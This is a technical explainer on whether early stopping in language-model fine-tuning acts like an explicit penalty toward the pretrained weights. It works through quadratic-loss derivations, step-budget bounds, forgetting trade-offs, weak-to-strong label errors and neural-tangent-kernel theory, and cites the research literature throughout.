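# Early stopping in fine-tuning as a constraint toward the pretrained weights

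## Fine-tuning, early stopping and penalties toward the starting weights

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned general abilities from a large body of data. A language model learns these abilities in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text over an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as calling software tools, answering legal questions or refusing dangerous requests. It starts from the pretrained weights, so a run that stops after few steps ends near them, and much of what the model could do before may survive.

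A developer can also directly penalize distance from the starting weights, by adding a term to the training objective that grows as the model moves away from them. Early stopping saves computing time, while a penalty requires a stored copy of the original model and one more setting to tune. Whether early stopping can replace the penalty depends on how each affects a training run.

### How training moves a model

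The numbers inside a network are its weights, or parameters. A large language model has billions of them, which we can write as one long vector $w$. The loss $L(w)$ is a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training examples. In pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

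Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

The factor $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the training set is an epoch. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step. To choose between checkpoints or learning rates, developers keep a validation set. *Regularization*, a chapter of McGill University lecture notes, describes this as data that the model never trains on, used to estimate performance while choosing settings.

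Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, written $w_0$. If the model has already been tuned to be helpful and safe, $w_0$ refers to the weights after that tuning.

Two forms of fine-tuning appear often in the research. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. Lambert describes it as the stage that teaches format and prepares the model to follow instructions. Preference tuning works on whole responses, training the model on judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Lambert associates it mainly with style and with a smaller gain in ability.

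### Three ways to stay near the start

Early stopping means ending training while further steps would still lower the training loss. The developer may fix the number of steps in advance or watch a signal during training. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the usual version of the second method, called a patience criterion. The developer checks the validation error after each epoch and ends the run when the error has not fallen by more than some small amount for a set number of epochs. Language-model fine-tuning runs are short anyway. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) gives the convention as two to five epochs.

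A short run cannot take the weights far. The step budget, meaning the sum of the learning rates over all the steps, makes this precise. If no gradient along the way is longer than some number $G$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|w_T - w_0\| \le G \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t$$

where the left side is the ordinary straight-line distance between the final and the starting weights. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 have the same budget, 0.01, as a hundred steps at 0.0001. The bound is only a ceiling, since successive steps may partly cancel, and two runs with equal budgets can end in quite different places. Still, it shows that the number of steps is half of the matter and the learning rate the other half.

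The most direct penalty acts on the weights themselves. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed several penalties of this kind for image classifiers and recommended the simplest as a baseline. They named it L2-SP, for the squared ($L^2$) distance from the starting point:

$$\Omega(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w - w_0\|_2^2$$

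Training then minimizes $L(w) + \Omega(w)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty relative to the loss on the data. The formula differs by one symbol from weight decay, a standard penalty on $\|w\|_2^2$ that draws every weight toward zero. Li and his co-authors argued that zero is the wrong reference for a network whose starting weights carry knowledge, because weight decay tends to move the network away from them. When the new task requires a new final layer, that layer has no pretrained weights to return to, so they kept ordinary weight decay for it. They also remarked that early stopping already gives fine-tuning an implicit bias toward the initial solution, and presented their penalty as the explicit counterpart.

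Distance between weights is only a proxy for what most developers care about, which is what the model does. A weight that has no influence on the outputs can move a long way without consequence, while a small shift in an influential one can change many answers. Hence the distinction between parameter distance, a measure of how much the weights have changed, and behavioral distance, a measure of how much the outputs have changed on given inputs. The usual behavioral measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes $x$,

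$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that a base model answers some question "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning it gives each answer probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{tuned}) = 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

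The divergence depends on the order of the two models. With the tuned model first, the same change gives 0.511. If fine-tuning instead moves the probabilities the other way, to 0.999 for "yes" and 0.001 for "no", the divergence with the base model first is 0.367. This is almost the same as before, because the tuned model now almost never answers "no", which the base model answered one time in ten. With the tuned model first, the divergence is only 0.100.

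From here on, forward KL means KL(base || tuned), with the base model first. Usage varies in the literature. Lambert uses "forward" for the version that puts the training target first, and that target need not be the base model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known family of preference-tuning methods, the penalty Lambert describes puts the tuned model first and uses responses that the tuned model generates.

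A KL penalty adds a multiple of this divergence, averaged over some set of inputs, to the loss. The choice of inputs determines which predictions the penalty protects. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applies the penalty to data like that used in the model's earlier training, which preserves the old predictions while leaving the model free to fit the new data. A penalty on the new task's own prompts would work against the changes the developer is training for.

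### Better results, retention and wrong labels

People who recommend stopping early have different benefits in mind, and the benefits do not always arrive at the same step.

The classical aim of early stopping is better performance on the new task. A network with far more weights than examples can overfit, meaning that it fits every example perfectly but still does badly on new cases. Early stopping limits overfitting. According to Dive into Deep Learning, it helps little when the labels are clean and the classes truly separable, but becomes crucial when the labels contain errors or the outcome is partly random. For this aim, the validation error on the new task is a suitable signal for when to stop.

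Performance on the new task does not directly measure forgetting, which is the loss of performance on tasks that the model could do before fine-tuning. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a tool-use task with various learning rates and batch sizes, always for two epochs. The settings with the best tool-use score caused severe forgetting. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points less on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on a suite of earlier abilities. Someone who looked only at tool-use scores would have chosen the settings with the higher score and had no reason to suspect the forgetting.

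Joshi and his co-authors observed that catastrophic forgetting began early in the aggressive run they examined, and concluded that cutting the number of epochs would not prevent it. This complicates the idea that stopping early protects old abilities. Early stopping helps only if the model learns the new skill before it loses old ones, and at a high learning rate that may not happen.

The remaining aim, resistance to wrong labels, comes up when the labels are worse than those the model could produce itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies this case by training a more capable model (the strong student) on labels from a less capable one (the weak supervisor). The hope is that the student learns the task without the supervisor's mistakes. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures what share of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels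 the student closes. If the supervisor scores 60%, the correctly trained model 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 50%.

When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on a reward-modeling task (predicting which responses people prefer) often rose and then fell well before the end of a single epoch. The student was learning the supervisor's errors as a pattern, not memorizing individual examples, because it had not seen any example twice. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) likewise attributes overfitting in strong models to their ability to fit erroneous labels.

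Validation labels from the weak supervisor contain the same kinds of errors as its training labels, so a model that learns to imitate those errors will appear to improve. Oracle early stopping avoids this by choosing the best checkpoint using correct labels, which the method is not supposed to have. On language tasks in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, oracle stopping gave a performance gap recovered (PGR) 10 percentage points higher than stopping on the weak labels, so there was a better stopping time that the weak labels could not be used to find.

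Dive into Deep Learning cites older research in which networks fit correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones, which is a reason for optimism about label errors. That research concerned label noise, however, and a weak supervisor's mistakes may be systematic. If an error follows a simple rule, a network can learn the rule early.

### A point on a path, or a different path

If the data, their order, the learning rates and the starting weights are fixed, an ordinary training run passes through one sequence of weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$, and early stopping can only return a member of that sequence. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) describes the ideal case in a simplified network, where at some point in training the model has picked up the remaining signal but has not yet begun to use spurious features. If the useful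 and harmful changes happen together, no stopping time can keep the useful ones without the harmful ones.

A penalty alters the steps themselves. With L2-SP the update becomes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \alpha\,(w_t - w_0)\big)$$

The extra term is zero at $w_0$, so the first step is the same as without a penalty. After that the two runs follow different paths, and the penalized run can settle at weights the ordinary run never reaches. This difference may matter little if a well-chosen stopping time gives weights close to the penalized solution. In simple models the two solutions are closely related. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved bounds on the gap between them in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a theory in which stopping acts as a quadratic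 penalty that depends on the data and weakens as training continues. L2-SP, by contrast, treats all directions alike and keeps the same strength throughout.

Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the planned end of a run, so a run planned for 500 steps differs from the first 500 steps of a run planned for 5,000. Choosing the length in advance therefore changes the path of the weights slightly, even with no penalty.

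### Comparing methods on a frontier

A single pair of scores per method seldom shows which method is better. Suppose an early-stopped model scores 60% on the new task and 70% on old ones, while a penalized model scores 65% and 66%. A model that was never fine-tuned would forget nothing, so the penalized model may have forgotten more only because it learned more.

The remedy is to train many models with each method and plot new-task performance against old-task performance. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, did this with dozens of settings per method to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. For each method they drew a Pareto frontier, the learning-forgetting frontier, which shows the best old-task performance the method achieved at each level of new-task performance. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, plotted a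 similar trade-off for methods that update different parts of a network. In their sweep, more learning generally came with more forgetting up to a point, beyond which some settings left the model worse at both the new and old tasks than it was at the start. These runs lie inside the frontier, so a developer would have no reason to choose them.

The points on the early-stopping frontier are checkpoints from a single run, while those on the penalty frontier come from runs with different penalty strengths. If the two frontiers coincide, early stopping had the same effect as the penalty, as far as the tests can show. If the penalty frontier is higher, the penalty changed the training path and reached models that early stopping could not.

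The comparison is fair only if the learning rate is properly tuned for both methods. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT forgot much more than reinforcement learning at equal new-task performance. Joshi and colleagues later found that SFT was often competitive with a method built to reduce forgetting when its settings were chosen for both gain and retention. Joshi and colleagues offer two rules for picking a point on the frontier. One maximizes the sum of the new-task gain and the change in old-task performance. The other maximizes the gain while keeping forgetting below a limit, such as two percentage points.

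The measured loss also depends on which old tasks are tested. In the experiments of Joshi and his co-authors, most of the loss appeared in tests where the model has to write something, such as code or mathematics, while multiple-choice scores fell comparatively little. Lin and colleagues used HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as the old task in their plot, so the plot may understate the loss. If the supervisor is weak, performance on the new task must also be measured against correct labels, or copying the supervisor's errors will count as learning.

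There are several kinds of evidence on stopping and penalties, some stronger than others. Theory can show exactly when and why the two coincide, but only under its assumptions. For instance, Sun and Raskutti prove that a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) reaches low error on the new task if training stops at a suitable time and the network is wide enough to behave almost linearly around its starting weights. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that an idealized student model fits every correctly labeled training example if training stops at the right time. Neither result establishes that a commercial model behaves the same way.

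Measurements of weight change and KL divergence in real networks can show whether a stopped model is close to its start, but a correlation between distance and forgetting does not establish the cause. Controlled experiments come closest to a direct answer because researchers can hold the model and data fixed and vary only the stopping time or the penalty, though the results may still depend on the model size and the range of learning rates. Published training recipes record what developers chose for models that people actually use, but they seldom include the most informative run for this question, which would use the same recipe with a penalty and no early stop.

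## When stopping early acts like a penalty

If the loss is quadratic, a smooth bowl around a single best point $w^*$, we can use simple algebra to work out how closely a stopped run resembles a penalized one. A real network's loss has a far more complicated shape, but the quadratic case shows which features of a run determine whether the two methods agree.

### The quadratic case

The bowl may be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. With a suitable choice of perpendicular axes, the loss splits into one term per axis:

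$$L(w) = L(w^*) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the new task's training loss along axis $i$. When it is large, even a small error in the weights along that axis raises the loss a lot, but when it is close to zero, the weights can vary widely along that axis with little effect on the loss.

Take a single axis and drop the index. The slope there is $\lambda(w - w^*)$, so a gradient step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to $w^*$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. After $t$ steps from $w_0$, a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ of the distance remains, and the run has covered the fraction

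$$f_{\text{stop}} = 1-(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

provided that $\eta\lambda$ is below 1, so that no step overshoots.

Now add the L2-SP penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w-w_0\|^2$ and train to the very end. At the minimum the pull of the data and the pull of the penalty cancel, which means $\lambda(w-w^*)+\alpha(w-w_0)=0$. Solving for $w$ shows that the penalized model has covered

$$f_{\text{pen}} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

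of the same distance. Li and colleagues reach this formula in an appendix, although they write the penalty there without the factor of one half that the formula needs.

Both methods move the weights furthest along steep directions and hold them back along flat ones. When $\eta\lambda t$ is small, the first fraction is approximately $\eta\lambda t$. When $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, the second is approximately $\lambda/\alpha$. The two agree to first order if

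$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\eta t}$$

so doubling the number of steps is roughly the same as halving the penalty. They part at the next order. With $x=\eta\lambda t$, a long run covers about $x - x^2/2$ and the penalized model about $x - x^2$, so the stopped run goes further.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, the run lasts 20 steps, and the loss has one steep direction with curvature 1 and one flat direction with curvature 0.01. The matching penalty is $\alpha = 1/(0.1\times 20) = 0.5$. The last column below uses a weaker penalty, chosen so that the penalized solution moves as far along the steep direction as the stopped run does.

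| Direction | Stopped after 20 steps | Penalty, α = 0.5 | Penalty, α = 0.138 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (curvature 1) | 0.878 | 0.667 | 0.878 |
| Flat (curvature 0.01) | 0.0198 | 0.0196 | 0.0674 |

The first two methods agree to within about 1 percent in the flat direction, but stopping covers 1.32 times as much in the steep one. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that this ratio always lies between 1 and 1.2985 for gradient flow, which is gradient descent idealized to have infinitely small steps. With steps of ordinary size, the ratio can slightly exceed that limit, as it does here.

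No choice of $\alpha$ makes the two methods equal in every direction at once. A penalty whose strength varies with the curvature does, however. Ali and colleagues derived it, and in the present notation its strength along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ is

$$\alpha_t(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda}{(1-\eta\lambda)^{-t}-1}$$

In the example, this is 0.138 for the steep direction and 0.495 for the flat one. Stopping early therefore acts like a penalty that is weaker in directions where the loss on the new data is steeper.

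*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* recovers this penalty from trained models without assuming the formula. The experiment trained a linear regression with ten weights on 1,000 synthetic examples and stopped after 500 steps. Ten such runs on separate datasets were enough to reconstruct the predicted penalty. A simpler penalty, fitted to a single run, did not match the prediction, but training to convergence with it reproduced the stopped weights exactly. This agreement is a weak test of the theory because the simpler penalty had ten adjustable strengths to fit ten weights. It does show that two quite different training paths can end at the same weights, and that one finished model is not enough to determine which penalty stopping resembles.

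### What the mismatch costs

Ali and colleagues also compared how far each method's estimate lay from the true coefficients in least-squares regression, where using an L2 penalty is called ridge regression. At $\alpha = 1/t$, with $t$ now standing for continuous training time, the expected squared error of the stopped estimate is at most 1.69 times that of the penalized one. If each method uses its own best setting, and the true coefficients are equally likely to lie in any direction from the starting point, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 coefficients, it was 1.0036.

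Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, found a gap of at most 3 percent in a similar linear model. They attribute the gap to using one stopping time for all directions. Each direction learns at its own speed and has its own best stopping time, which depends on its curvature and on the noise in the data. If all the curvatures were equal, the best stopping time would do as well as the best penalty.

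The gap in error between early stopping and a penalty can be permanent even when it is small. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (Stark and Steinberger, 2025) reports that a well-chosen penalty can come close to the best achievable error in high-dimensional regression, while well-chosen stopping does so only in degenerate cases. Some of these comparisons favor the penalty by assumption, though. If the required change is equally likely in every direction, and the noise and coefficients are Gaussian, the L2 penalty is optimal. Ali and his co-authors point out that stopping is optimal under a different assumption, which is in effect that changes tend to be larger along steep directions. Nobody knows in general which assumption suits the fine-tuning of a language model.

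These results all concern error on a single task. Continual regression is closer to fine-tuning, because the model learns a series of tasks, starts each one from the previous task's weights, and has to do well on the old tasks too. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) extends the equivalence to this setting, using a matrix that adjusts the learning rate by direction. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, analyzed both a penalty toward the previous weights and a fixed number of steps per task. With suitable settings, both methods have the same guarantee that after $k$ tasks in random order, the expected loss over all tasks is at most of order $(\log k)/k$. Karpel and Soudry (2026), in *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear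 Regression*, found that well-tuned stopping nearly matches the best L2 penalty when there are many tasks.

These theoretical results are the most favorable to early stopping as protection against forgetting, but they rest on assumptions that fine-tuning may violate. Levinstein and her co-authors assume that one set of weights solves every task perfectly, so the tasks never conflict. Karpel and Soudry draw the inputs of every task from the same kind of random distribution, with equal variance in all directions, so no direction is consistently steep for old tasks and flat for new ones.

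### Small movements and large losses

That case deserves attention, because a pretrained model and a narrow new task may well disagree about which directions matter. Suppose that the pretraining loss is at a minimum at $w_0$, with curvature $\kappa_i$ along the same axes as before. A displacement $d_i$ along each axis then raises it by approximately

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \kappa_i\, d_i^2$$

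This is only a rough guide, because pretraining usually ends before its loss reaches a minimum, and the pretraining and fine-tuning losses may have different principal directions of curvature. But it is enough to distinguish how far the weights move from how much the pretraining loss rises.

Let $w^*$ lie one unit away in each direction of the earlier example, so that the fractions in the table are also the displacements. If the pretraining curvatures are 0.1 along the new task's steep direction and 10 along its flat one, the stopped run raises the pretraining loss by

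$$\frac{1}{2}\left(0.1\times 0.878^2 + 10\times 0.0198^2\right) \approx 0.04$$

If we swap the two curvatures, the increase is about 3.86, almost a hundred times as large. The new task, the stopping time and the final weights are the same in both cases, and so is the parameter distance, 0.88. Monitoring only that distance would therefore not distinguish the harmless run from the damaging one.

Replacing stopping with L2-SP does not remove the problem. With $\alpha=0.5$ the penalized model forgets less than the stopped one, 0.024 in the first case and 2.22 in the second, but it also learns less, with a new-task loss 0.060 above the minimum compared with 0.012 for the stopped run. A weaker penalty, $\alpha=0.138$, is a fairer comparison because it brings the new-task loss to nearly the same level as stopping does. In the first case it causes more forgetting than stopping, 0.061 against 0.041,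 because it lets the weights move further along the flat direction, where the old abilities are easily damaged. In the second case forgetting is about 3.86 with either method.

So the plain penalty changes the path without necessarily improving the tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. Stopping does better in the first case because the directions that matter little for the new task happen to be the ones that matter for pretraining performance. A penalty can protect such directions by weighting them more heavily, as penalties based on Fisher information try to do. In the second case, the new task requires a change in exactly the direction that old performance depends on, so any method that makes the change will reduce old performance.

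### How far a step budget can take the weights

For plain gradient descent, the bound from the previous section (the step budget times the largest gradient norm $G$) holds whatever the shape of the loss.

A second bound uses the drop in the loss instead. If the gradient does not change too abruptly and the learning rate is small enough, each step lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta_t}{2}\|\nabla L(w_t)\|^2$. Adding up these decreases, and then applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the lengths of the steps, gives

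$$\|w_T-w_0\|^2 \le 2\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\right)\big(L(w_0)-L(w_T)\big)$$

For convex losses, which have no separate valleys, this also follows from a theorem that Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*. The argument above doesn't require convexity, but it does require gradients computed on the whole training set. In the running example, where the budget is 2, the first bound limits the distance to 2.0 and the second to 1.40. The weights actually move 0.88.

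Under the second bound, a model that already does the new task well cannot move far from its pretrained weights, even with a large training budget, because its loss cannot fall much. Unfamiliar data, or data with many wrong labels, leaves room for the weights to move further.

Adam, an optimizer in wide use for language models, needs a separate estimate. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The ratio is usually between −1 and 1, so each weight moves by at most about $\eta_t$ per step. It can briefly be larger, by a factor of about three at the usual settings, when a big gradient follows a long quiet period. Ignoring those moments, for a model with $d$ weights,

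$$|w_{T,i}-w_{0,i}| \lesssim \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t \quad\text{for each weight, and}\quad \|w_T-w_0\| \lesssim \sqrt{d}\,\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t$$

The limits no longer depend on the length of the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the steps of plain gradient descent ten times longer but barely changes Adam's. The limit on each weight is informative because, with a budget of 0.01, no weight moves much more than 0.01. The limit on the whole vector is less informative. For seven billion weights, the factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 84,000, and a run would reach the limit only if each weight moved steadily in one direction.

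### Few steps or small steps

Because the fraction covered depends mainly on the product $\eta t$, a developer can often lower the learning rate instead of shortening the run. In the example, halving the rate and doubling the steps to 40 changes the fraction covered in the steep direction only from 0.878 to 0.871. Karpel and Soudry similarly find that, for a given number of tasks, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps per task.

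The exchange fails when the steps are large. Two steps at a learning rate of 1 have the same budget of 2, but the first step already reaches the optimum in the steep direction. After both steps, the flat direction has covered 0.0199, practically the same as before. A high learning rate therefore removes the protection of the steep directions almost at once, and stopping a few steps sooner will not restore it. This may partly explain why Joshi and colleagues saw forgetting begin so early in their aggressive run, although a quadratic model cannot confirm it.

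Noise is another difference, because gradients from small batches contain a random component. If this component is independent from step to step, with variance $\sigma^2$, its accumulated variance is about $t\eta^2\sigma^2$, which is the budget $t\eta$ times $\eta\sigma^2$. Many small steps therefore accumulate less noise than a few large ones with the same budget. They also train the model on more of the data. Stopping after a tenth of an epoch leaves nine tenths of the examples unused, while running the full epoch at a tenth of the learning rate uses them all.

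### Where the equivalence fails

The result holds in weaker forms when the loss is not quadratic. For any convex loss with a smoothly changing gradient, Wu and colleagues compared the weights after $t$ steps of gradient descent with the penalized solution at $\alpha=1/(\eta t)$. Their displacements from the starting weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Paik and colleagues instead show that the stopped model's training loss plus a penalty of strength $1/(2\eta t)$ is no higher than the lowest total that any weights can achieve under a penalty four times as strong.

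These guarantees are broad but loose. Wu and his co-authors give an example with just two training points in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. As training continues, the distance between the stopped and penalized solutions grows to infinity, however one matches stopping times to penalty strengths. It grows extremely slowly, and under a common condition on the data it shrinks to zero instead. The guarantees also assume convexity, which does not hold for networks because the fine-tuning loss is non-convex in the parameters, according to *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). Sun and Raskutti extend the comparison to networks through an approximate link to kernel ridge regression.

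Momentum changes the match even for a quadratic loss. It adds a fraction of the previous step, commonly 0.9, to each new one, so under a steady gradient the weights eventually move ten times as far per step. The matching penalty is then closer to $0.1/(\eta t)$. Momentum can also carry the weights past the optimum. In the example's steep direction, a run with momentum 0.9 overshoots by 60 percent after nine steps. A penalized solution always lies between $w_0$ and $w^*$, so no positive L2-SP penalty corresponds to that checkpoint.

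If the axes of the example coincide with individual weights, Adam moves along both at about the same speed because it divides out the size of the gradient. After five idealized steps of 0.1, the model has covered half the distance in both the steep and flat directions. With the favorable pretraining curvatures, 0.1 and 10, the pretraining loss rises by about 1.26, roughly thirty times the increase after 20 steps of plain gradient descent. In a real network, the steep and flat directions each combine many weights, so the effect is probably less extreme, but a short Adam run may still move the weights along the flat directions.

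A changing learning rate matters less if the product $\eta t$ is replaced by the sum of the rates, which the theorem of Paik and colleagues allows. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that under general schedules the stopped solution still solves a generalized ridge problem. The number of steps alone can mislead, though. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the first half of the run contributes three quarters of the sum, so stopping halfway removes only the last quarter.

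Ordinary weight decay pulls weights toward zero, even those that the new data do not affect. With a decay strength of 0.1 and a budget of 0.01, such a weight shrinks by only 0.1 percent, so a short run also limits this damage. With a budget of 1, it shrinks by almost 10 percent.

The largest difference appears when training continues to convergence. In the example, after 2,000 steps without a penalty, the weights have moved all the way along the steep direction and 86 percent of the way along the flat one. With pretraining curvatures of 0.1 and 10, forgetting rises from 0.04 to about 3.8. With a penalty of $\alpha=0.5$, forgetting stays at 0.024 however long training runs, because the penalty changes the point training converges to.

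However long training runs without a penalty, the weights never move in directions where the curvature is exactly zero, because the gradient in those directions is also zero. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace. A linear model with more weights than examples always has one, and Paik and colleagues show that gradient descent in such a model converges to the perfect fit closest to the starting weights $w_0$. The solution under an L2-SP penalty approaches this fit as the penalty's strength goes to zero. Training therefore preserves any old ability that depends only on the frozen directions.

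## Theory for networks that start from pretrained weights

With a squared-error loss, the quadratic analysis also applies to any network whose outputs change linearly with its weights. No real language model is linear in this sense, but a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and a run that stops early moves the weights only a short distance.

### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

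Sun and Raskutti build their theory on this approximation. Let $f(w,x)$ be the single number that a network with weights $w$ outputs for input $x$. Near the pretrained weights,

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

They prove that its error during fine-tuning shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the transformer's width.

Under the approximation, a training step on an example $x'$ changes the output at another input $x$ in proportion to

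$$k(x,x') = \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x')$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter for both inputs, and zero when training on one leaves the output for the other unchanged. After fine-tuning, the network equals the pretrained one plus a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training example. Fine-tuning therefore amounts to kernel regression on the difference between the target and pretrained functions. The same formula implies that fine-tuning can change the output for an old-task input only if the kernel links that input to some of the new examples. Sun and Raskutti do not analyze this consequence for forgetting.

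The best length of the run depends on the noise in the labels and on the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the $N \times N$ matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)/N$. If the loss is half the mean squared error, these eigenvalues are the curvatures of the quadratic case. The stopping rule goes back to Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*. Let $S$ be the step budget used so far. The part of the error that comes from not having learned the target yet, the squared bias, is at most of order $1/S$. The part that comes from fitting noise, the variance, is of order

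$$V(S) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_i \min(\lambda_i S,\,1)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Each direction counts fully once $\lambda_i S$ reaches 1, so the sum is roughly the number of directions the model has learned. As training continues, the bias falls and the variance rises. The rule ends the run at the last step before $V(S)$ exceeds $1/(4e^2S)$.

Suppose there are 100 examples, the noise variance is 1, and ten of the matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. The rule then allows a budget of about 0.58. Doubling the noise's standard deviation halves the budget to 0.29, and quadrupling the number of examples raises it to 1.35.

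Sun and Raskutti give two reasons why a few epochs of fine-tuning usually suffice. First, a model that starts close to the target has less bias to remove, so the variance matches the remaining bias sooner and the best stopping point comes earlier. Second, the kernel of a real network drifts during training, which adds an error that can only grow with the number of steps.

At the best stopping time, their theorem bounds the squared error on new inputs by a constant times $N^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. If the eigenvalues fall off as $k^{-2\beta}$, with $\beta$ above one half, they expect the faster rate $N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$.

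The stopped model is again close to a penalized one. Kernel ridge regression penalizes the size of the fitted function, which in the linearized network is the same as an L2-SP penalty on $w-w_0$. Raskutti and his co-authors proved error bounds of the same form for both methods, with the reciprocal of the ridge strength replacing the step budget. More steps therefore correspond to a weaker penalty, as in the quadratic case. Sun and Raskutti set the ridge strength equal to the learning rate times the number of steps, but it should be the reciprocal of that product.

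Their experiments used GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they computed the kernel on 100 examples, estimated $\beta$, and then fine-tuned on training sets of different sizes. Within each group of three tasks, those with faster decay performed better. Among the classification tasks, sentiment in Amazon reviews had the fastest decay ($\beta=0.62$) and came close to its best accuracy with fewer than 500 examples. RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, had the slowest ($\beta=0.51$) and performed worst.

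This is weaker support than it looks. With those two values of $\beta$, ten times as much data would divide the error bound by 3.6 for the reviews and by 3.2 for RTE, and that difference is too small to explain much of the gap. The gap may instead exist because the pretrained model was closer to the target on the reviews. The experiments also did not test the stopping rule. The theory's optimal stopping time cannot be computed in practice, so Sun and Raskutti used held-out data to decide when to stop. They did not compare early stopping with using a penalty.

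Two assumptions limit what the theory can explain. The first is that label noise is independent across examples and averages to zero. A weak supervisor's systematic mistakes violate this assumption and become part of the target function, so the stopping rule is not designed to stop training before the model learns them. The second is that the pretrained weights lie within a distance of order one over the square root of the width from their random starting values, which means pretraining leaves the kernel almost unchanged. In this theory, pretraining therefore helps by bringing the model's outputs closer to the target, and hardly at all by giving it better features.

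### Is real fine-tuning linear?

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested the linear approximation on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). They used RoBERTa-base, a small masked language model, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. On 12 of the tasks, kernel regression with the pretrained network's gradients consistently did about as well as fine-tuning. This shows that the pretrained features were good enough for those tasks, but fine-tuning might still have changed them. Malladi and colleagues therefore also checked whether the linearized network reproduced the gains from fine-tuning and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Only eight tasks consistently passed all the tests, and the thresholds were lenient, since a linearized network passed if it recovered half of the improvement.

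When the prompt phrased the task as filling in a blank, as in pretraining, the kernel came within 3 points of fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was as large as 16 points without a prompt. On TREC, a question-classification task whose prompt was only a colon, fine-tuning with 64 examples per label reached 93.2% accuracy and the kernel reached 77.8%. The linear approximation therefore works best when the pretrained model can nearly do the task already.

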